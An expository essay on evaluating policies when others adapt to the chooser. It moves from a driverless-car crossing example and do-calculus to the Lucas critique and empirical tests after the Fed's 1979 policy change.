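# When an AI system's choices change the behavior of those who model it

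## How to evaluate a choice when others predict the chooser

Policy evaluation means estimating what would happen if an agent (a person, government, company or AI system) behaved differently. The usual method is to assume that the agent's behavior changes while everyone else's stays the same. This method fails when other people act on their expectations of the agent, as lenders, business rivals, pedestrians and the overseers of AI systems do. When the agent starts to behave differently, their expectations eventually change, and their own behavior changes as a result. Economists know one version of this problem as the Lucas critique. Philosophers have long argued over another, Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted a player's choice before the player makes it.

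### A car at a crossing

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company runs driverless cars in a town. The cars currently hold their speed when someone is waiting at the curb. In 20% of these encounters, the person steps out anyway and forces the car to stop, which delays it by 10 seconds, so the average delay is 2 seconds per encounter. The company is considering making its cars slow early for anyone at the curb, which would delay them by 1 second every time. It would accept up to 3 seconds of extra delay per encounter for the sake of safety and the town's goodwill.

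A few months after the cars start slowing down, people in the town have learned to expect it, and they step out in 60% of encounters. The total is then 1 + 6 = 7 seconds, which is 5 more than before, and the company would have done better to leave the cars as they were. An analyst who assumes pedestrians will behave as they do now would miss this. They would add 1 second for slowing to the current 2 seconds for people stepping out and get 3, which is only 1 second more than now and well within the budget.

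The idea comes from Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a short account of his game-theoretic paper on pedestrians and automated cars. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians today mostly give way to cars even where they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted and they have far more to lose. A car that reliably brakes and obeys the law removes that doubt. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, when Millard-Ball replaced the conventional car in his model with a self-driving one, the pedestrian stopped yielding and won the game. The result comes from a model, and at the time he had not tested it on a street.

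There is little direct evidence. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) cites earlier work for the claim that people quickly learn to push in front of a robot that always stops. In its own experiment, 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a real vehicle with a top speed of 0.2 meters per second. The vehicle used the same strategy throughout, so the experiment could not show how people adapt to a new one. The safety passenger had to make an emergency stop three times, and the pedestrians involved explained afterwards that they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three stops are only anecdotal evidence, but they are relevant because these people walked aggressively because they knew somebody would stop the vehicle. The 60% in the example is still made up, but the direction of the change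 is at least believable.

### Acts, policies and responses

An *act* is a choice on a single occasion, such as this car slowing for this pedestrian. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation, such as slowing for everyone who waits at a curb. A *modeler* is anyone who predicts the agent and acts on the prediction. The *response function* describes how the modelers' behavior depends on the agent's policy. We know two points of this function for the crossing, where 20% of people step out if the cars never slow and 60% step out if the cars always slow.

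Suppose a straight line joins the two points. Write s for the share of encounters in which the cars slow early, and q(s) for the probability that a pedestrian steps out. Then q(s) = 0.2 + 0.4s, and the average cost in seconds is

s + 10 × q(s) = 2 + 5s.

Going from s = 0 to s = 1 adds 5 seconds, 1 from the slowing itself and 4 from the pedestrians' response. (The straight line is a simplification. A real response might stay flat until people notice the change and then jump.) If the company can accept at most 3 extra seconds, the pedestrians' response can add no more than 2, so the new rule is worth having as long as no more than 40% of people end up stepping out.

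The four possible combinations of car and crowd, in seconds per encounter, look like this:

| | People expect cars to hold their speed (20% step out) | People expect cars to slow (60% step out) |
|---|---|---|
| This car holds its speed | 2 | 6 |
| This car slows early | 3 | 7 |

In either column, slowing takes 1 second longer than not slowing. One car's choice on one occasion can't change the column, because the person at the curb formed an expectation from many earlier encounters. A new policy changes that expectation too, so it moves the whole town from the top left to the bottom right. Someone deciding whether to slow one car, once, should compare the options within a column. The analyst mistakenly did the same for a decision that would apply every time.

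### Conditioning and the do-operator

The same distinction has a standard notation. Let D stand for the car's act (1 if it slows, 0 if it holds its speed), P for the pedestrian's (1 for stepping out, 0 for waiting) and U for the company's utility, which here is just the seconds lost with a minus sign. Assume that pedestrians make up their minds before they can see what this particular car is doing. Three equations then describe an encounter:

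D = whatever the policy prescribes

P = 1 with probability q, and otherwise 0

U = −D − 10P

One way to judge slowing is by *conditioning*, which means treating the act as evidence and estimating what usually accompanies it. E[U | D = 1] is the average utility over encounters in which the car slowed. Suppose the company has logs from human drivers in the same town. Half the encounters took place on busy streets, where 30% of people step out, and half on quiet ones, where 10% do, so the overall rate is again 20%. The drivers slowed early in 80% of the encounters on busy streets and 20% of those on quiet ones. Four out of five encounters with slowing were therefore on busy streets, and people stepped out in 26% of them all. Conditioning gives an average loss of 1 + 2.6 = 3.6 seconds. This is 0.6 seconds more than the overall 20% rate would give, because the drivers slowed more often where people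 were already more likely to step out.

The *do-operator*, written do(D = 1), removes that distortion. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, describes it as a minimally invasive intervention that sets a variable to a value and leaves every other relationship as it was. To apply it, one replaces the equation for D with D = 1, keeps the equations for P and U, and solves. Since the value of D now comes from outside the model, it carries no information about the street, so people step out at their overall rate of 20% and the time lost is 3 seconds.

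*Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) traces the procedure to a 1943 paper by the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined a government that keeps national income at a chosen level by adjusting its spending. To predict consumption under that plan, Haavelmo altered the equation for income and kept the equations for consumption and private investment. In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified this by deleting the income equation instead of altering it. Later writers applied the operation to causal diagrams by erasing the arrows that point into the variable. Economists still dispute which cases the method covers. *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo* (Heckman and Pinto, 2013) argues that the diagrams cannot in general handle variables that cause each other.

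Nothing restricts the operator to acts. One can just as well set the policy, and the two results for the crossing are

E[U | do(act = slow)] = −(1 + 10 × 0.2) = −3

E[U | do(policy = always slow)] = −(1 + 10 × q(always slow)) = −(1 + 10 × 0.6) = −7

The first is an *act-level intervention*, in which the modelers' behavior stays fixed. The second is a *policy-level intervention*, in which their behavior depends on the policy. The analyst who came up with 3 seconds used the do-operator correctly but applied it to one car's act, when the company was choosing a rule for the fleet.

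*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares all three calculations (condition on the decision, intervene on the decision, intervene on the rule behind it) and matches them to rival theories of rational choice. It also notes that a randomized trial measures the effect of an act only if a predictor could not have foreseen who would get which treatment. Suppose each car at the crossing flips a coin at every encounter to decide whether to slow. Pedestrians come to expect slowing half the time, and on the straight-line response 40% of them step out, whichever way the coin falls. The car loses 5 seconds in encounters where it slows and 4 in the others. However long the trial runs, it will measure a difference of 1 second, because both groups of encounters share the same pedestrians. To measure the other 4 seconds, the company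 would have to assign whole towns to one rule or the other and wait for the residents to learn how the cars behave.

Conditioning can also give the policy-level answer when the data come from many towns. If the cars always slow in some towns and never in others, and everyone has had time to adjust, then every encounter in which a car slowed comes from a town where 60% of people step out. Conditioning on slowing then gives 7 seconds, because whether a car slowed shows which policy its town has. This works only if the towns were alike to begin with. If companies had introduced early slowing mainly where pedestrians were already bold, the comparison would wrongly count that boldness as an effect of the rule.

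Letting others respond need not make things worse for the agent. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) call the two kinds of intervention post-policy and pre-policy, and work through a job market example. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and may or may not go to university. The firm's automated hiring system has access only to the worker's education. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. Suppose someone forces the worker to attend after the firm has settled its hiring rule. The worker averages 3.5 if the rule gives graduates jobs and −1.5 if it rejects them. Either can happen, because in one equilibrium (a pair of rules that neither side gains by changing alone) nobody goes to university, so the firm loses nothing by having a rule that rejects graduates.

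In the policy-level version, a lottery sends half of all workers to university, and the firm knows this when it sets its rule, so a degree is no evidence of temperament. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker and loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, so it does best to hire everybody, and the worker averages 4.25. Part of that improvement comes from half the workers not having to study. But even if everyone had to attend, a firm that could respond to the policy would hire the graduates, so the worker would average 3.5 and a result of −1.5 would no longer be possible.

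### The crossing as a mechanized graph

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The ordinary diagram of the crossing has three nodes, for the car's act, the pedestrian's act and the company's utility, with an arrow from each act to the utility. There is no arrow from the car's act to the pedestrian's, because the pedestrian decides first. If people waited to see the car slow before stepping out, that arrow would exist, and an act-level calculation would include their reaction. The calculation omits only their reactions to what they expect the car to do.

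A *mechanized graph* adds a second layer, with one node for each variable's mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The car's policy sits above the car's act, and the pedestrians' habit of stepping out or waiting sits above the pedestrian's act. (The utility also has a mechanism, the number of seconds subtracted for each event, which stays the same here.) Each mechanism has an arrow down to its own variable. Another arrow, the response function, runs from the car's policy to the pedestrians' habit. MacDermott and colleagues' graph of Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with a predictor in the pedestrian's place.

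An act-level intervention cuts the arrow from the policy to the car's act. The act then affects utility only directly, by 1 second, because it has no path to the pedestrian. A policy-level intervention sets the policy itself, which affects utility through the car's act, by the same 1 second, and also through the pedestrians' habit and resulting behavior, by another 4 seconds.

The arrow in the upper layer departs from ordinary causal modeling, which usually assumes that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one gives no information about the others. Hammond and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in games, because players choose their rules in light of each other's. If the company also revised its policy whenever the pedestrians' habits shifted, a second arrow would run back and form a loop, which may have several solutions or none. Fixing the policy from outside removes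 the arrow into it, and with it the loop.

Repeated play is the easiest place to see what it means to intervene on a mechanism. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. A mouse that has learned to go right finds the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenter swaps the two probabilities for one trial, the mouse still goes right and its chance of finding the cheese falls to 30%. If the experimenter swaps them for every trial from then on, the mouse learns to go left and its chance returns to 70%. The one-trial swap changes a single episode, while the lasting swap changes the mechanism. In the crossing example, the equivalents are slowing one car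 once and slowing every car until people in the town notice.

### Which relations survive a change

The statement that 20% of pedestrians step out is a *reduced-form relation*. It summarizes past data and may hold only under the policy that produced them. A *structural relation* stays the same under a stated class of policy changes. If the company has it right, the response function q(s) is structural for changes in how often the cars slow. The analyst mistakenly applied a reduced-form relation to a policy under which it no longer held.

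Haavelmo gave this idea its classic form in 1944, under the name of autonomy. His illustration was also a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can work out exactly how its top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal, and can use that knowledge to drive. But the relation depends on every part of the engine staying as it is, and a single worn part can make it fail. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have more autonomy because they hold whatever happens to the parts. How much autonomy a relation has depends on which changes one is considering. Haavelmo also distinguished autonomy from persistence. A relation can hold for decades simply because nobody has disturbed the conditions it depends on, and its long record then doesn't help predict what a new policy will do.

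The company could also try to estimate the trade-off behind the response function, which is how pedestrians weigh lost time against danger. If that trade-off stayed the same when the car's policy changed, the company could work out how pedestrians would respond to rules that no one has tried. Soni and Fox estimated it for their 27 pedestrians, measuring how bad a collision was by the delay a person would accept to avoid one. The best fit was 3 seconds, but they would expect something more like millions of seconds in real traffic. To explain the gap, they point to the very low speeds in the experiment and to the discomfort of a near miss, which may be what people were really avoiding. So the trade-off also depended on the setting, and a company that applied the 3-second figure to a street with cars at full speed would badly overestimate how many people step out.

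The response function q(s) also depends on the street's design and on how strictly jaywalking laws are enforced. Millard-Ball mentions that planners could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, fencing off the sidewalk and cracking down on jaywalking. With a fence along the curb, far fewer than 60% of people would step out in front of a car that always slows, and the company would need a new q(s) before it could evaluate any rule.

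## Lucas's investment tax credit

In the 1960s and 1970s, economists who advised governments compared policies much as the analyst at the crossing did. They estimated how households and firms had behaved in the past and assumed they would behave the same way under a new policy. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that these comparisons gave no useful information about what the policies would do, however well the estimates fitted the past. One of the paper's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The usual method probably made a temporary credit look several times weaker than it was, whereas the analyst's mistake at the crossing made a policy look better than it was.

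### The standard method

The method described the economy with an equation of this form:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, such as consumption, investment and prices. x(t) is the outside influences, including those a government controls, such as tax rates, and ε(t) is a random shock. Economists chose the form of F in advance, then used past data to estimate θ, a list of numbers such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend. To compare policies, they wrote down a future path of x for each one and ran every path through the same F with the same θ.

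This works only if θ stays the same whichever path the government chooses. But θ summarizes the decisions of households and firms, and how much they save or invest depends on the incomes, prices and taxes they expect. As Lucas points out, anyone who holds θ fixed while changing the policy therefore assumes that people's expectations stay the same when the future changes.

Consumption is the simplest case. In Milton Friedman's theory, households spend a fixed share of their permanent income, roughly the average they expect to earn over the long run. They estimate it from past incomes, so if many past raises were temporary, they will be slow to treat a new one as lasting. For illustration, suppose households spend 90% of permanent income, put a weight of 0.4 on the latest year when they forecast future income, and value next year's income at 95% of this year's. Past data will then show that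 an extra $100 of income raises spending by about $39 in the first year and, if the income stays up, by $59 in the second.

Now the government announces that it will pay every household an extra $100 a year forever. Households don't have to guess whether this will last, so they spend $90 more in the first year. An economist who relied on the past data would have forecast $39. The estimate was accurate for the kind of income change that had produced it, but the new policy creates a different kind. In this case the forecast error disappears after some years. If the payment grew by a constant percentage every year, the proportional error would generally never disappear.

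### Policy as a rule

Lucas's remedy was to add an equation for the policy:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

The numbers in λ define the government's rule, for example how often it offers a tax credit and how long it keeps one, and η(t) is a random disturbance. Choosing a policy now means choosing λ. Changing λ changes the path of x, as before, but also changes θ, so the economist has to estimate the function θ(λ).

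In the crossing example, λ would be the share of encounters in which the cars slow early, and θ(λ) corresponds to the response function q(s). The standard method changes x and holds θ fixed. This is an act-level intervention, but economists were using it to choose between lasting policies.

The economist John Cochrane, quoted in Econlib's *Cochrane on Rational Expectations*, applies this to central banks. He thinks a bank should ask whether to start following a rule of raising rates in situations like the current one. He doesn't consider "should we raise the funds rate?" a well-posed question, and compares it to asking "should we cry wolf?"

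Thomas Sargent, who worked closely with Lucas, used American football to explain the idea in 1980. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. On the fourth it often punts, or kicks the ball far downfield, because a failed attempt would give the opponents the ball on the spot. If the league allowed more than four downs, teams would have little reason to punt on the fourth, but someone who relied only on the old statistics would expect them to keep doing it. A correct forecast would require knowing what the team is trying to achieve and working out its best play under the new rules.

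A commentary from FEE, a free-market foundation, describes a similar case in football. Under a proposed overtime rule, a team that opened with a field goal would no longer win immediately, because its opponents would get a turn with the ball. The opponents would know they had to score to stay in the game, so they would never punt on fourth down. Teams in that position score more often than on a typical drive, so a forecast based on typical drives would underestimate how often they score.

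### Buying a machine this year or next

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Congress introduced one in 1962, and five years later the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson published estimates of how such measures affect investment. Their method summarizes the tax system's effect in a single number, the rental price of capital, which is a firm's cost of using a piece of equipment for a year. According to the Johns Hopkins University lecture notes *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*, the amount of capital a firm wants is proportional to its output divided by the rental price. A credit lowers that price, so firms want more equipment.

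Lucas considered this work an example of the state of the art at its best, but he objected to one assumption, that firms regard every tax change as permanent. The assumption matters because a machine lasts longer than a year, and its value next year depends on whether buyers can still get the credit then.

Suppose a machine costs $100 and the credit is 10%. The machine wears out at 15% a year (δ = 0.15), and the firm's cost of capital is 14% (r = 0.14). Lucas takes both rates from Hall and Jorgenson; the price and the credit are invented. The profit tax can be left out because it multiplies every effect of the credit by the same factor.

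If there is never a credit, the firm pays $100 for a machine, or $114 including a year's cost of capital. At the end of the year it has 85% of the machine left, worth $85, so a year's use has cost $29.

If the credit is permanent, the firm pays $90, which comes to $102.60. After the year, the used machine is worth only 85% of $90, or $76.50, because anyone can buy a new one for $90. The year's use costs $26.10, and the credit saves the firm $2.90.

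If the credit is available this year and certain to be gone next year, the firm again pays $90, but the remaining 85% is worth the full $85. The year's use now costs $17.60, so the credit saves $11.40. This is almost four times as much, because the firm got a discount that next year's buyers won't get. Firms that planned to buy next year therefore have a strong reason to buy now.

Usually firms can't be certain either way. Lucas assumed that a credit which is off this year will be on next year with probability q, and that a credit which is on will stay on with probability p. (This q is unrelated to the one at the crossing.) Firms know both numbers. The cost of using the machine for a year is then

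credit off: 114 − 0.85 × (100 − 10q) = 29 + 8.5q

credit on: 102.6 − 0.85 × (100 − 10p) = 17.6 + 8.5p

Switching the credit on lowers the cost by the difference, 11.4 + 8.5(q − p). For a credit of any size, the reduction per dollar of credit is

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

Lucas also assumed that customers' demand follows a straight line, so the extra capital that firms want is proportional to this expression. Hall and Jorgenson's assumption amounts to setting q = 0 and p = 1, which leaves r + δ = 0.29. Other values give much larger effects:

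| How the credit behaves | q | p | Effect per dollar of credit | Compared with a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly ever offered, but permanent once it is | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Equally likely next year whether on or off now | same as p | same as q | 1.14 | 3.9 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 0.2 | 0 | 1.31 | 4.5 |
| Offered every other year | 1 | 0 | 1.99 | 6.9 |

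A higher q makes the effect larger because firms that expect a credit soon put off their purchases. A lower p makes it larger because firms that can use the credit now expect to lose it if they wait.

The third row gives Lucas's more realistic estimate, which he meant only as a rough guide. It assumes that firms reach the amount of capital they want within a year, and he expected a somewhat smaller ratio with more realistic delays. *Anticipated Tax Changes and the Timing of Investment*, which covers 1954 to 1985, found that investors seem to have taken changes in the tax code into account in their plans. This is some evidence that firms think ahead as the calculation assumes, but it doesn't support the particular figure of 4.5.

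### Switching the credit on and adopting the rule

The figure of 4.5 compares years with and without the credit in a country where firms already know p and q. Lucas warned that it doesn't measure what happens when a country that has never had a credit adopts such a rule.

With q = 0.2 and p = 0, using the $100 machine for a year costs $17.60 when the credit is on, $30.70 when it is off, and $29 in a country that never offers a credit. The cost is highest in the off years because a machine bought then will lose value if a credit makes new ones cheaper the next year. Firms therefore want less equipment in those years than they would if the credit didn't exist.

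The credit is off in five years out of six, so the average cost is $28.52. Adopting the rule lowers the average cost by only 48 cents, while switching the credit on under the rule lowers the cost by $13.10. Because demand follows a straight line, the rule raises the average amount of capital firms want by about 1/27 of the jump that occurs when the credit comes on. Most of that jump is purchases that firms would otherwise have made in other years. This may suit a government that wants to shift investment from booms to recessions, but a government that wants more investment overall would be badly misled if it judged the rule by the years when the credit is on.

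Switching the credit on for a year is an act, and adopting the rule that governs it is a policy. Unlike the pedestrians, firms can see the act before they respond, so the act-level calculation leaves out only changes in p and q, which are what firms believe about the rule. (The policy-level figure of 48 cents also assumes that firms have already learned the new rule and that nobody saw it coming, although in practice firms often hear about a tax reform long before it passes.)

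### The slope of the Phillips curve

Another of the paper's examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, sellers can see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises unexpectedly, they can't tell whether demand for their product has risen, which would make it profitable to produce more, or all prices have risen. They judge by how much each kind of price has varied in the past. If the variance of prices in individual markets is 4 and that of the general price level is 1, they attribute 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the surprise to their own market. A price that is 10% higher than expected then affects output as if the product had become 8% more valuable. If erratic policy raises the variance of the general price level to 16, the share falls to 4/(4 + 16) = 20%, and the same surprise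 affects output as if the product had become only 2% more valuable. The slope of the curve, which is the response of output to inflation, falls to a quarter of what it was.

Output in this model depends only on inflation that people didn't expect. Suppose inflation averages 3% for many years. In a year when it reaches 5%, output is higher than normal, and an economist with data from the period will find what looks like a stable trade-off. But if the government then keeps inflation at 5%, sellers come to expect it and output returns to normal. *Lucas Critique* (Ljungqvist, 2018) calls the belief that policy could exploit the Phillips curve a classic example of the error.

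### Preferences and technology

To calculate θ(λ) for a rule that no government has tried, economists have to assume that something stays the same. In this tradition, they usually choose preferences and technology, meaning what people want and what they can produce. The tax calculation varied p and q but held fixed the rate at which machines wear out, the output of each machine and the customers' demand curve. For the Phillips curve, the fixed element is sellers' willingness to work more now and less later, which Lucas expected to be fairly stable over time and similar in countries at the same level of development.

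Simulations can show how much this assumption helps with prediction when it is true. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) used economic models in which preferences and technology don't change with the policy rule, and trained neural networks to predict how the simulated economies would develop. Networks trained on a single rule were accurate in ordinary conditions under that rule but often failed under a different one. Xu then trained them on the same amount of simulated data, but included other rules and rare events. This reduced errors under the new rule by a factor of 10 to 280 where that rule pushed the economy outside its usual range. No real country could supply such data because its history contains only the policies it actually had. The economic model can generate the data, but their accuracy depends on its assumptions about preferences and technology.

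Those assumptions may not hold for real economies. Swaine's *Are Taste and Technology Parameters Stable* tested a model of the US economy built on preferences and technology and found extensive instability. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) calls it "mind-boggling" that Lucas and his followers consider such models immune to his critique. The models also assume that everyone's plans are compatible and that people correctly anticipate future prices. If a new policy disrupted those plans for a few years, forecasts for that period could be wrong even if preferences and technology were stable.

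### Good forecasts and useless simulations

Lucas praised the short-term forecasts of the models of the time and tried to explain how they could be good when the policy simulations were not. Forecasters rarely used data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and shifted a forecast up or down if the last few had been off in the same direction. If θ were fixed, they would have had no reason to ignore old data, and their estimates should have become steadily more precise. These practices make sense if θ drifts. Next quarter's θ will be close to this quarter's, so a forecast for next quarter can be accurate. But if the drift is a random walk (a series of independent random steps), uncertainty about θ keeps growing the further ahead one looks, so a long-run simulation provides almost no information.

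Looking only a few quarters ahead doesn't always avoid the problem, because some policies change θ immediately. When a government imposes an income tax surcharge that it says is temporary, households spend nearly as much as before, so they immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income.

A good fit to past data is no safeguard either. Lucas and Sargent report in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* that the new models, in which people forecast as well as their information allows, fitted the past about as well as the older Keynesian ones. But the two kinds of model had very different implications for policy, so the fit could not show which one to trust. Lucas and Sargent add that whether a model's parameters survive a change of policy is an empirical question, and economists still disagree about the answer. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026)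 contrasts Glenn Rudebusch, who found that the critique had modest importance for models of monetary policy, with Jesper Lindé, who argued that the usual test can't detect the problem in small samples.

Lucas describes forecasting with θ(λ) as harder than the old method but "entirely operational", as long as the government follows a fairly simple rule that people understand. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, read him as making a broader claim, that nobody can estimate how policy affects the economy when policy also reacts to the economy. They think he overstated his case and that this helped to discourage useful work on stabilization for about two decades.

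Without such a rule, his own method fails too. If a government changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, people will notice only gradually and may mistake much of what they see for noise, so an economist can't predict how θ will change. The same is true of policies that depend on fooling people. Lucas preferred rules partly for this reason. He argued that economists can compare rules scientifically but have no way to do the same for unplanned decisions. He did not claim to have shown that rules produce better results than leaving decisions to officials.

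The 1962 tax credit was also new. Evaluating it properly requires knowing what rule firms thought Congress was following, and they had little experience to judge from until Congress began switching the credit off and on. The Senate Finance Committee's *Investment Credit and Accelerated Depreciation* (1966) recommended suspending the credit from October 10, 1966 to the end of 1967, but Congress restored it in the spring of 1967. While working on that bill, the committee rejected House provisions that it feared "might dilute the effectiveness of future temporary tax measures", so its members were already considering how one decision would affect the response to the next. In 1969 the committee preferred repeal to another suspension, partly because switching the credit off and on was hard to administer. *Investment Tax Credit* (Rosacker and Metcalf, 1992) records that the credit came back in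 1971 and that Congress repealed it again in 1986. Five switches in the 24 years after 1962 would be very little data for estimating p and q, even if Congress had followed the same rule throughout.

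## Changes of monetary policy and whether estimated relations broke

To find out how badly estimated relations fail in practice, economists need a large change of policy that people noticed. Many of those who have tried used the policy change that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made in October 1979. They still disagree, partly because the usual tests could easily miss a real effect.

### The Federal Reserve in October 1979

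US inflation was about 12% a year when Paul Volcker, two months after becoming Fed chairman, announced that the Fed would concentrate on limiting bank reserves, and so the money supply. It would let short-term interest rates rise as far as this required. The Fed returned to roughly its old procedures in 1982 but kept responding more strongly to inflation than it had before Volcker. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, assume, broadly in line with earlier estimates, that the Fed eventually raised its interest rate by 0.4 points for each extra point of inflation before Volcker and by 1.5 points afterwards. When inflation rises, the weaker response makes borrowing cheaper after adjusting for inflation, while the stronger one makes it more expensive.

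The Fed had adopted a new policy in the same sense that a company does when it makes all its cars slow down. This began a new *regime*, a period in which one policy rule is in force and people expect it to be.

The change also shows up in the interest rate itself. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, used data from 1966 to the third quarter of 1979 to estimate how the Fed's main interest rate had depended on inflation, its own past values and the output gap (how far output is above or below the level the economy can sustain). Their equation's typical error was 0.77 percentage points in those years and 1.85 points from then until 1997. One formal test detected a break in 1979, but another did not. Estrella and Fuhrer accepted the break partly because they already knew what the Fed had done that October.

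Olivier Blanchard published an early study of the effects of the Fed's change in policy in 1984. He checked whether relations estimated before the change, including the Phillips curve, still held afterwards. If firms and unions had believed that the Fed would bring inflation down, they would have settled for smaller increases in prices and wages, and inflation would have fallen faster than the old Phillips curve predicted. Blanchard found little direct effect of this kind until 1982.

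The other was the term structure of interest rates, the relation between short-term and long-term rates. A ten-year rate is roughly the average of the short-term rates investors expect over the ten years, plus a premium for risk. Economists usually estimated the relation from current and past short-term rates, so the estimates depended on how investors thought the Fed behaved. Blanchard found a clear effect on this relation.

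Bond traders can change their prices within minutes, while many wage contracts run for years, so one would expect this difference if people learned the new rule gradually. But the change in the term structure doesn't prove investors expected lower inflation, because they may only have noticed that short-term rates had become more erratic.

### Super-exogeneity

In 1983, Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined *super-exogeneity*, a property that a relation needs to survive a change of policy. Roughly, a relation has it if its parameters stay the same when the process that generates the policy variable shifts. The shift is essential, because stability under an unchanged policy may be only what Haavelmo called persistence.

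Suppose households hold 2% less cash for each percentage point by which they expect next quarter's interest rate to be higher. Under the old policy rule, 90% of any rate increase remains a quarter later, so an economist who compares cash holdings with the current rate will find that holdings fall by 1.8% per point. Under a new rule, only 50% of an increase remains, and the economist will find a fall of 1% per point. The relation fails the test because its parameter changed when the behavior of interest rates did. If households responded only to the current rate, the parameter would be the same under both rules and the relation would pass.

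To test the Lucas critique, an economist first checks that the equation for the policy variable broke, then checks whether the equation for households or firms broke too. If only the policy equation broke, the result counts as evidence against the critique for that household or firm equation.

### Relations that seemed to survive

The critique did badly by this standard. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) examined every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical support for the critique. In their own example, the demand for money in the United Kingdom, super-exogeneity tests gave evidence against the critique, and they cite numerous other studies with similar results. A later meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), found some apparent support in the literature, but none remained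 after it discounted models with questionable specifications.

Estrella and Fuhrer applied the same test to Lucas's proposed solution. They compared forward-looking equations, which contain people's expectations of the future, with backward-looking ones, which contain only past values. The backward-looking Phillips curve predicts inflation from the previous four quarters of inflation and last quarter's output gap. It accounted for 81% of the variation in inflation between 1966 and 1997, and a similar equation for output accounted for 90%. The forward-looking equations fitted worse than a simple average would have. The two kinds of equation require different estimation methods, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the gap is very large. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that some forward-looking models may also be less stable across changes of policy than the backward-looking ones they were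 supposed to replace.

A backward-looking equation may survive a change of policy because the change was too small to matter, or because people forecast by looking at the past and keep doing so when policy changes. If the change was too small, the equation could still fail after a larger one, so Estrella and Fuhrer warn that stability in past data doesn't guarantee stability under an untried rule.

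Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, argued that the effect exists but is small. He used a model in which people have rational expectations, meaning that their forecasts are as good as their information allows. Under the weaker of his rules, the Fed raises its rate by 1.1 points per point of inflation and by 0.5 per point of the output gap. Under the stronger one, it raises it by 2.5 and 1.0. The difference is roughly as large as the historical one. Rudebusch's formula then gives the share of an output gap that carries over to the next quarter, for given interest rates and inflation:

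| How much behavior depends on expectations | Weaker rule | Stronger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A little | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Moderately | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Almost entirely | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Rudebusch considers the two middle rows realistic and the last one extreme. In the third row, an economist who kept using the old figure after the change would predict that 0.87 points of a 1-point gap remain when the true figure is 0.79. That error is much smaller than the one in Lucas's tax example, where the usual method was probably wrong by a factor of four or five. If output reacts twice as strongly to interest rates, the drop in the last row grows from 0.28 to 0.42.

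Rudebusch then generated artificial data from a model he had estimated for the US economy, with changes in the Fed's rule like those other economists had measured. He fitted standard backward-looking equations to these data and tested them for breaks. The equations seemed very stable, even though the rule had changed and everyone in the artificial economy knew it.

### How often the tests detect a break

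Another possible explanation for that last result is that the tests are bad at finding breaks. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, had already argued this in reply to the earlier literature. He simulated an economy in which changes of policy had large effects on the estimated relations, and found that the super-exogeneity test could not detect these effects in small samples. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's type of model reproduces the ups and downs of real economies poorly, and that it described policy by the money supply, which is hard to interpret for much of the postwar period.

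Lubik and Surico repeated the exercise with the kind of model that Rudebusch preferred. They generated 20,000 samples, each with 82 quarters of data under the old rule and 61 under the new one, which is about as much data as economists usually have for the United States. Because they had changed the rule themselves, they could count how often each test detected the change. They set each test to give a false alarm in 5% of samples in which nothing had changed.

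The standard Chow test compares how well a single equation fits the whole period with how well separate equations fit the two parts. It assumes that the random errors are equally large in both parts. But the new rule also made the simulated economy calmer. The typical error in the inflation equation fell from 1.55 to 0.65, and for output it fell from 1.79 to 0.88. Lubik and Surico therefore also tried a version of the test that allows for this. They detected the change in the following shares of samples:

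| Equation | Standard test | Test that allows for calmer data | The same, with 150 quarters under each rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3% | 17% | 12% |
| Inflation | 9% | 45% | 78% |
| Interest rate | 91% | 94% | 99% |

The tests nearly always detected the change in the Fed's behavior but rarely detected the resulting changes in the equations for output and inflation. For output, the standard test detected the real break less often than it would have reported a break if there had been none.

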